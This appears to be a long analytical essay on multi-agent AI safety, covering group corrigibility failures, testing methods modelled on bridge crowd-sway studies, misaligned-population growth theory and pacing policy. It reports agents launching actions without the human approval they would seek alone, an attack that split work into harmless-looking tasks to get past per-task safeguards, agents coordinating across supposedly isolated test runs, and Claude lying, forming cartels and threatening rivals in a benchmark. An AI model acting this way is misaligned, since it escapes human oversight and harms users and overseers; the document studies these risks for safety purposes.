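Suppose two agents each control one of a firm's advertising campaigns. Each expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's. An agent acting alone waits for approval, because 0.48 is below the limit for launching without it. But if both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40 percent going to the first and 60 percent to the second. Launching the first campaign then takes money away from the second, which the first agent expects to make a loss. So if the second campaign is going ahead, the first agent expects its own to improve the result by 0.38. The variance of that estimate is only 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so the agent launches without asking. The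 second agent does the same for similar reasons. Both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice.

In this example, a lone agent only narrowly prefers waiting, which it values at 0.49, to acting, which it values at 0.48, but the failure doesn't depend on the margin being this small. By the same formula, both agents could launch without approval for any expected profit between 0.3 and 0.5, if the expected loss from the other campaign is equal to that profit.

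Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility carries over to a group of any size if the values of the agents' actions add up, because one agent's action then doesn't affect the value of another's. Small departures from this can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would add 0.55 by launching it, which is over the limit.

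The main analysis assumes two agents and one human. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and do not learn. Communication might help them agree to wait, or it might make the outcome worse. The result shows that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee how they will behave together. It does not show how often language models would fail in this way. The failure also does not require a critical number of agents, since two are enough.

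Anderson describes a real attack that exploited a similar gap. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other instances, which got past safeguards that judged each task separately. People planned this harm, so it did not emerge from a group of harmless agents.

### Four kinds of test

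Tests differ in how much of the crowd's effect they include.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in a still medium | What the agent can do, and whether it misbehaves without outside influence | Its response to the effects of other agents |
| One agent in a medium moved as a crowd would move it | The direction and strength of its response, and triggers it shares with its copies | Responses that change with experience, and media nobody thought to move |
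| Groups of increasing size | The whole feedback loop, including unexpected influences | Thresholds above the largest group tested, and the effects of other developers' agents |
| Observation in use | The real mixture of agents and media | Dangers that have not yet appeared, including thresholds that the population has not reached |

Most safety tests of AI models put one agent in a medium that nothing else is changing. Bridge engineers have gone further by testing walkers one at a time on a moving surface.

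### Single walkers on moving platforms

In *Experimental identification of pedestrian-induced lateral forces on footbridges*, Ingólfsson, Georgakis and colleagues (2011) had 71 adults walk one at a time on a treadmill. The treadmill was still at first, then moved from side to side by 4.5 to 48 millimetres at 0.33 to 1.07 hertz. A companion paper, *Pedestrian-induced lateral forces on footbridges*, reports that the walkers' forces acted as negative damping. The size of these forces depended on how the walker's step rate compared with the treadmill's side-to-side frequency.

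Bocian, Burn and colleagues (2017), in *From phase drift to synchronisation*, tested 15 people on a treadmill mounted on a moving platform, in 137 runs of two to three minutes. The belt automatically matched each person's walking speed, so people could speed up or slow down in response to the platform's movement. The movement had practically no effect on the timing of their steps in 96 runs. The walker fell into step with the platform in only nine runs, and did so intermittently in seven of those.

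The table uses figures that Bocian and colleagues collected from laboratories and real bridges. It also shows the critical number each would imply for a deck with damping of 50,000 N·s/m, the round figure from the earlier example.

| Where engineers measured the force | Push per walker, in newtons for each metre per second | Critical number for the example deck |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Ingólfsson and colleagues | At most about 200 | 250 or more |
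| Laboratory, earlier tests by Bocian and colleagues | About 150 | 333 |
| Millennium Bridge, London | 300 | 167 |
| Changi Airport footbridge, Singapore | 376 | 133 |
| Clifton Suspension Bridge, Bristol | 160 and 210 | 313 and 238 |
| Pedro e Inês footbridge, Portugal | 300 | 167 |

Tests of single walkers correctly showed that people feed energy into the sway, but mostly found a weaker effect than tests on bridges did. An engineer who relied on them could have allowed about twice as many people onto the deck as the London figure would permit. Bocian and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. People in a dense crowd walk more slowly than people on a treadmill, which may strengthen the effect. In five runs, the platform also shifted the timing of the walker's steps slightly without fully synchronizing them with its motion, which could increase the push.

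The laboratory figures do surprisingly well on the Millennium Bridge's north span, the one span where engineers tested for the critical number directly. With Arup's formula, the figures give a critical number of 110 to 146 people. That is closer to the test result of 166 than the 73 people the formula gives for a push of 300. The agreement may be partly luck, because the span's damping is uncertain. Still, a test of one walker can give a useful estimate of the critical number if engineers also know the deck's damping.

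The tests of adaptive cruise control worked the same way. Gunter and colleagues correctly predicted from one car's responses that a line of such cars would amplify a change in speed.

### Disturbing the surroundings of one AI agent

An equivalent test for an AI agent would change its surroundings the way many other agents would, then measure how its actions change. The tester could lower a price, fill a message board with other agents' decisions or make a queue reject some of the agent's requests. Flint and colleagues did something similar when they predicted a group's choices from one model's responses to made-up histories.

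Suppose a queue can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and 400 agents each make one new request a minute. A test of a single agent shows that it answers every rejection with three more requests in the next minute. If a burst brings 1,200 requests, the queue rejects 200. The next minute brings 600 repeated requests and 400 new ones, so the queue can handle them all and the overload ends. But if the burst brings 1,400 requests, the queue rejects 400 and receives 1,600 in the next minute, then 2,200, and never recovers.

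The tipping point is a burst of 1,300 requests with 400 agents, and 1,100 with 800. If the operators want the queue to survive any burst of fewer than 1,200 requests, they can admit up to 600 agents. They can calculate this limit without running 600 agents, because they know the queue's capacity and have measured how one agent responds to rejection.

The calculation fails if the agent's response changes. An agent that remembers an hour of rejections may send more than three requests, or find a way around the queue. Agents can also adapt to each other, as happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that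 agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Mixed populations are another difficulty. Measuring models one by one might be enough if a tester knew every model in a market and how many instances of each were active. But a company usually cannot inspect other companies' agents or run them in its own tests. It can build stand-ins or use copies of its own agent, but Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than a joint test. In the cyberattack example, an agent's response may also depend on what it expects the others to do, so it may have no fixed response to measure.

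The hardest failure to prevent is overlooking a medium. The engineers who built the treadmills knew to move them sideways because crowds had already made bridges sway. OpenAI did not expect its package store to become a message board. Anderson reports a similar surprise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During cybersecurity tests that the Institute announced in August 2026, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. Some used accounts that other agents had created. The runs were meant to be independent, so even a test designed for one agent may involve several.

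### Adding agents gradually

Tests with real groups can reveal a medium that nobody had considered. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment, with a limited range of actions, and slowly making the test more realistic. Larger groups are expensive to test because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each test since the same starting point can lead to different results. Many tested groups are therefore small. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents that had email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. They found ten vulnerabilities, but a test of that size can't show what would happen with thousands of agents.

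Tests with small groups are more informative if testers measure how quickly a disturbance dies away. On the example deck with a critical number of 167, a slight sway halves in 3.1 seconds with nobody walking, 4.5 seconds with 50 people and 7.8 seconds with 100. The deck seems steady in all three cases, but dividing 1 by each time gives 0.32, 0.22 and 0.13, which fall along a straight line that reaches zero at 167 people. Engineers could therefore estimate the critical number without putting more than 100 people on the deck.

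Testers could try the same with AI agents by planting a false statement in groups of 10, 20 and 40 and timing how long the agents take to correct it. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend introducing faults, such as corrupted messages and missing agents, and measuring whether the system contains them, amplifies them or recovers. The straight line is a property of the bridge model, and nobody has shown that groups of AI agents follow one. Testers would also get no warning of a common trigger from slower recovery. Germany's solar inverters, for example, would have shown no sign of trouble until the frequency reached 50.2 hertz.

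Observing agents in use takes in the other agents and media that testers left out, but someone has to collect the results. In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal for "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases mainly record incidents that have already become public. Companies rarely share the subtler failures they find internally, although these could be the most useful warnings.

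### Tests with several agents in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anderson reviewed current practice in late August 2026 and found that system cards contained very few tests with several agents. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 had some basic tests of what agents can do together. The only other example was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

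Anderson describes these tests as covering the agents' abilities and their conduct towards rivals. They are not designed to find the number of agents at which a shared medium becomes unstable. Anthropic varied the number of agents in its game-building experiment, but that research was separate from the routine assessment of a new model. Anderson argues that testing one agent might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour as testing a group, but could not show how a larger group would develop or what it could do.

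### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is a report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the Australian government. They advise organisations to test the whole system under conditions close to its intended use, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. What this requires depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs all of them can assemble and test the group itself. Companies whose agents interact in a shared market should agree to compulsory joint tests in a shared environment. On the open internet no authority can require such tests, so each company has to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy and limit what its own agents can do.

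The report suggests caps on how many helper agents can run at once and automatic limits on how fast agents act, but leaves the values to the organisations that deploy the agents. It does not set a maximum number of agents, and it offers its measures as options, not requirements.

According to Reid and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, substantially expanded its coverage of AI agents. It found that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail, and that interactions between agents create further risks.

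In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced proposals from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The memo's title refers to "thresholds" for governing groups of agents. The proposals cover identifying agents, evaluating them, monitoring them, reporting incidents and creating incentives for responsible behaviour. The evaluation proposals include tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude, come into conflict or give in to hostile influence. Such tests would fill a gap in the system cards, but testers would have to vary the number of agents to find the critical number.

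### Why single-model tests remain necessary

Reid and colleagues call single-agent tests "necessary but not sufficient", and there is good evidence that they are necessary. In a study they cite, one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third checked it. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. Testing and improving the planner alone would have prevented many of these failures.

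One model's mistakes can also help predict those of other models. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, researchers compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A question that misleads one model in a test would therefore probably mislead many agents at once.

Some bad behaviour in groups comes directly from a model's training. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Finding the problem took a test with several agents, but Anthropic could fix it by changing how it trained one model.

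For some abilities, a group may not do much better than its members working separately. Anthropic found that coordinated groups discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. For that task, developers could estimate what a group can find by testing agents separately and adding up the results. Anderson doubts that this holds for real attacks, where many agents can act before defenders respond and can use one agent's discovery to decide where to look next.

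## Slow adoption as a way to control the size of the crowd

If a danger depends on how many agents share a medium, people can limit it by limiting the number. They can add agents in steps, measure how the medium responds after each step, and stop before the number becomes critical. Arup's engineers used a similar method on London's Millennium Bridge, adding walkers to the north span until the deck began to sway. They wanted to find the critical number and could safely exceed it, but anyone adding AI agents to a live market or network would have to stop before reaching it.

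### Choosing the size of each step

In a feedback loop like the one on the bridge, the response of the medium shows how much room is left. If each new agent adds the same amount to the loop,

number of agents ÷ critical number = 1 − (1 ÷ amplification)

Amplification is how many times larger the agents make an outside disturbance. Suppose 1,000 trading agents double the effect of a small test sale on the price. By the formula, 1,000 is half the critical number, so the critical number is 2,000. To keep amplification below 4, the operator would have to keep the number of agents below 1,500.

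The steps have to get smaller near the threshold. An operator who doubled the number of agents each time would go straight from 1,000, when the market is still fairly calm, to the threshold.

Each step must also last long enough for a problem to appear. On the example deck, where the critical number is 167, a slight sway takes 157 seconds to double when 170 people are walking. If ten more people joined every 20 seconds, nearly 250 would be on the deck by then.

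Gradual growth gives no such warning when the agents share a trigger. If Germany had added solar panels more slowly, the only benefit would have been fewer inverters to refit.

### A theory of misaligned populations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A month later, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) worked out in *Ecology of AI Agents* when such a population would grow. Their theory covers misaligned agents, which pursue goals their operators do not want and try to increase their own numbers. It doesn't describe harmless agents like the walkers on the bridge, but it does contain a critical number.

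The idea comes from ecology. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. When animals help each other in this way, a small population may die out even though a larger one would grow. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect.

For AI agents that work together, Crawley and Tanaka write

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

N is the number of agents, and dN/dt is how fast it changes. An attempt to add more agents lasts τ on average, and a joint attempt by N agents succeeds with probability p(N). Each success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. μ is the share of agents that drop out during an attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows only if p(N) is larger than μ ÷ κ.

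If the agents work separately, each has the same chance of success however many there are. Doubling the population doubles the gains and the losses, so a population that shrinks at one size shrinks at every size, and only a more capable model could make it grow. If the agents pool their discoveries, however, their chance of success rises with their number. A population can then become large enough to grow even though no agent in it has become more capable.

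Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so the critical success rate is 0.2. Suppose also that a lone agent succeeds 5 percent of the time and that groups do better according to

p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−0.05)

Each doubling of the group then reduces its chance of failure by about 3.4 percent. The success rate reaches 0.2 when the group size N is (0.95 ÷ 0.8)^20, or about 31.

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change in the population per attempt |
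|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −7.5% |
| 10 | 15% | −2.3% |
| 31 | 20% | None |
| 100 | 25% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 33% | +6.4% |

Stewards can decide how many people walk on a bridge, but above this threshold the agents multiply on their own. To stop a population of 100, people would have to remove about 70 agents. The rest would then tend to die out, even if nobody found them all.

In this example, if faster shutdowns raise the share of agents that drop out during an attempt from 10 to 15 percent, the critical success rate becomes 0.3 and the critical population rises from 31 to about 450.

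### Population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on small groups cannot show that larger ones are safe. In one of their examples, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds that the population would shrink, although a population of 463 of the same agents would grow. They propose "population pacing", in which developers run larger and larger groups in a controlled environment and measure how the success rate changes. The developers then use these measurements to estimate the critical population and keep the number of agents they deploy below it.

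Developers would need a new estimate for each model. If a better model raised a lone agent's success rate from 5 to 10 percent, the critical population in the worked example would fall from 31 to about 11. A population of 20 that was safe with the old model would then grow.

The estimates would currently be very uncertain. OpenAI has published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of attacks on software. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results at five settings for how much the agents reason. The fitted exponent ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, compared with 0.05 in the worked example. Putting the lowest and highest values into the example gives critical populations of about 970 and 12. Each fit uses only three points, and the test did not measure whether agents could increase their own number, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the formula is consistent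 with the data.

Developers already run much larger groups. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids move. That is more than 600 times the size of the largest group in its published results on security tasks.

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. The model assumes that the agents never run out of resources to gain and that the share they lose stays the same as their number grows. A larger population might be easier to detect, which would increase the losses. Agents can also get in each other's way, as the older models did in Anthropic's game-building experiment. When Crawley and Tanaka allowed for this congestion, their example population grew only if it had between about 760 and 2,610 agents. If the benefit of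 extra agents levels off early enough, no population grows. The theory is a good reason to vary the number of agents in tests, but it does not provide a number that developers could use as a limit.

### What slow adoption needs in order to work

Slow adoption can keep a population of agents safe only if someone counts the agents and can stop the increase. Trouble must also show before it does harm, and reducing the number of agents must end it. Finally, the number of agents at which trouble starts must stay the same.

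The number of users a company reports is a poor measure of the number of agents, because one user might run none and another might run hundreds. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. For its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI started about 10,000 agents without adding any users.

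A company that starts thousands of agents can count them, and could start 100 and then 1,000 before adding more. Counting is much harder when several companies' agents share a medium. Suppose a market has a critical number of 1,000 agents and five developers each run 300. Each developer is far below that number, but together they exceed it by 50 percent. Nobody counts the copies of models that people download and run on their own computers.

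The faster the number of agents grows, the earlier problems must show for people to react in time. Between 2023 and October 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users doubled about every eight months. If the number of agents in a medium grew at that rate and people needed three months to notice a problem, there would be 30 percent more agents by the time they noticed. Over the following year, ChatGPT's weekly users grew more slowly, by about 50 percent. At that rate, there would be 11 percent more agents. Growth that slow leaves a reasonable chance to react, but a run that starts thousands of agents within minutes leaves almost none. People must also act on what they notice. Some OpenAI staff saw agents using the first message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents kept running.

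Reducing the number of agents may not end the disruption if the remaining agents can read notes left by those that were removed. Removing agents also becomes harder once people depend on them. For example, a company that has closed its telephone support cannot switch off its customer service agents without leaving customers with no help.

The threshold is likely to move because a developer can replace the model behind a product for all its users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered people too much, and restored the old one within about a week, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). On a bridge, the equivalent would be everyone changing how they walk at the same moment. Suppose 600 agents share a medium with a critical number of 1,000. If an update doubles each agent's response to a disturbance, the critical number falls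 to 500, and the same 600 agents now exceed it.

Developers can reduce this danger by releasing the new version to a small share of users first. Central control also makes mistakes easier to reverse. OpenAI withdrew its update in days, while Germany took years to refit its inverters.

These conditions are easiest to meet when one company runs all the agents on its own systems. In an open market, competitors would have to cooperate to meet each one.

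### Limits on use and limits on development

Companies already have some ways to limit use. Anthropic makes organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But anyone can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The restriction therefore controls who gets certain abilities but doesn't limit how many instances run.

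AI companies also commonly limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. This protects a medium from one very active customer but not from a growing number of ordinary ones. If each customer can run 20 agents, 1,000 customers can run 20,000, and 10,000 customers can run 200,000.

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests. The pause keeps down the number of instances of these new models, but Anthropic imposed it out of concern about misuse, and it doesn't limit the number of instances of older models.

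Most other proposals concern how fast companies develop new models. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

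In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the pacing element would block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

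Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed the initial training of its next models from November to January or later. During the 14 days, it can still use the new model for safety and security work, and the waiting period does not limit how many instances it runs.

| Measure | Effect on numbers in use | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Access by application | Limits who can use a model, not how many instances they run | None |
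| Limits on usage rates | Cap each customer's use, not the total | None |
| Anthropic's pause in general release | Keeps down the number of instances of its new models | None directly |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | Asks for tools to slow it |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Postpone the arrival of later models | Slow it slightly |
| Amodei's proposed law | Could keep a model out of use, but sets no maximum number | Would slow it |
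| Population pacing | Sets a maximum number for each model | None directly |

Crawley and Tanaka present population pacing as an addition to the kind of pacing Amodei proposes. In their model, slower development makes the critical population fall more slowly, and a cap keeps the actual population below it. Neither would be enough alone if companies kept releasing better models or adding agents.

### Costs and objections

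Slowing adoption has drawbacks even when it prevents an accident. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because of its potential benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty. Slower adoption would postpone some of those benefits too. It can also prolong a danger if the new agents would make the medium more stable, as a few steadily driven cars do in traffic.

Slow adoption also slows learning about rare faults. If a fault appears on average once in every million days of an agent's work, 10,000 agents will reveal it after about 100 days, and a million agents will reveal it after about one day. The fault will also do more damage in the larger population, so starting small is still sensible when a fault could do serious harm.

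In return, slow adoption gives people time to strengthen the medium. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing might give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Fitting dampers during that time raises the critical number, but without such work, a delay only postpones when the population reaches it.

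Competition is a serious obstacle. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. However, Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh put the rise at about 8 percent in early trading, though one morning's price is weak evidence about the cost of a longer delay.

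Competition undermines a cap on the number of agents even more than it undermines a delay in training. A company that delays training its next model at least postpones that model. If it caps its agents instead, customers can go to a rival, and the shared medium may end up with just as many agents as before. The cap would protect the medium only if it covered all the companies.

A common cap would have to be divided among companies somehow. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules in their own favour. The same objection would apply to a cap that gave each company a share based on its current number of agents, because newcomers would get nothing. An auction would avoid that problem but would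 favour the richest companies.

Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that pacing is far too weak. He supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days per generation would then gain only 84 days. Waiting 90 days would gain about a year and a half, but Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop altogether. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 does not remove the danger.

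The main weakness of slow adoption is that it helps only if people can detect the dangerous threshold before they reach it. They have some chance of doing so when the hazard is a feedback loop, but perhaps none when it is a common trigger or a model that hides its goals.
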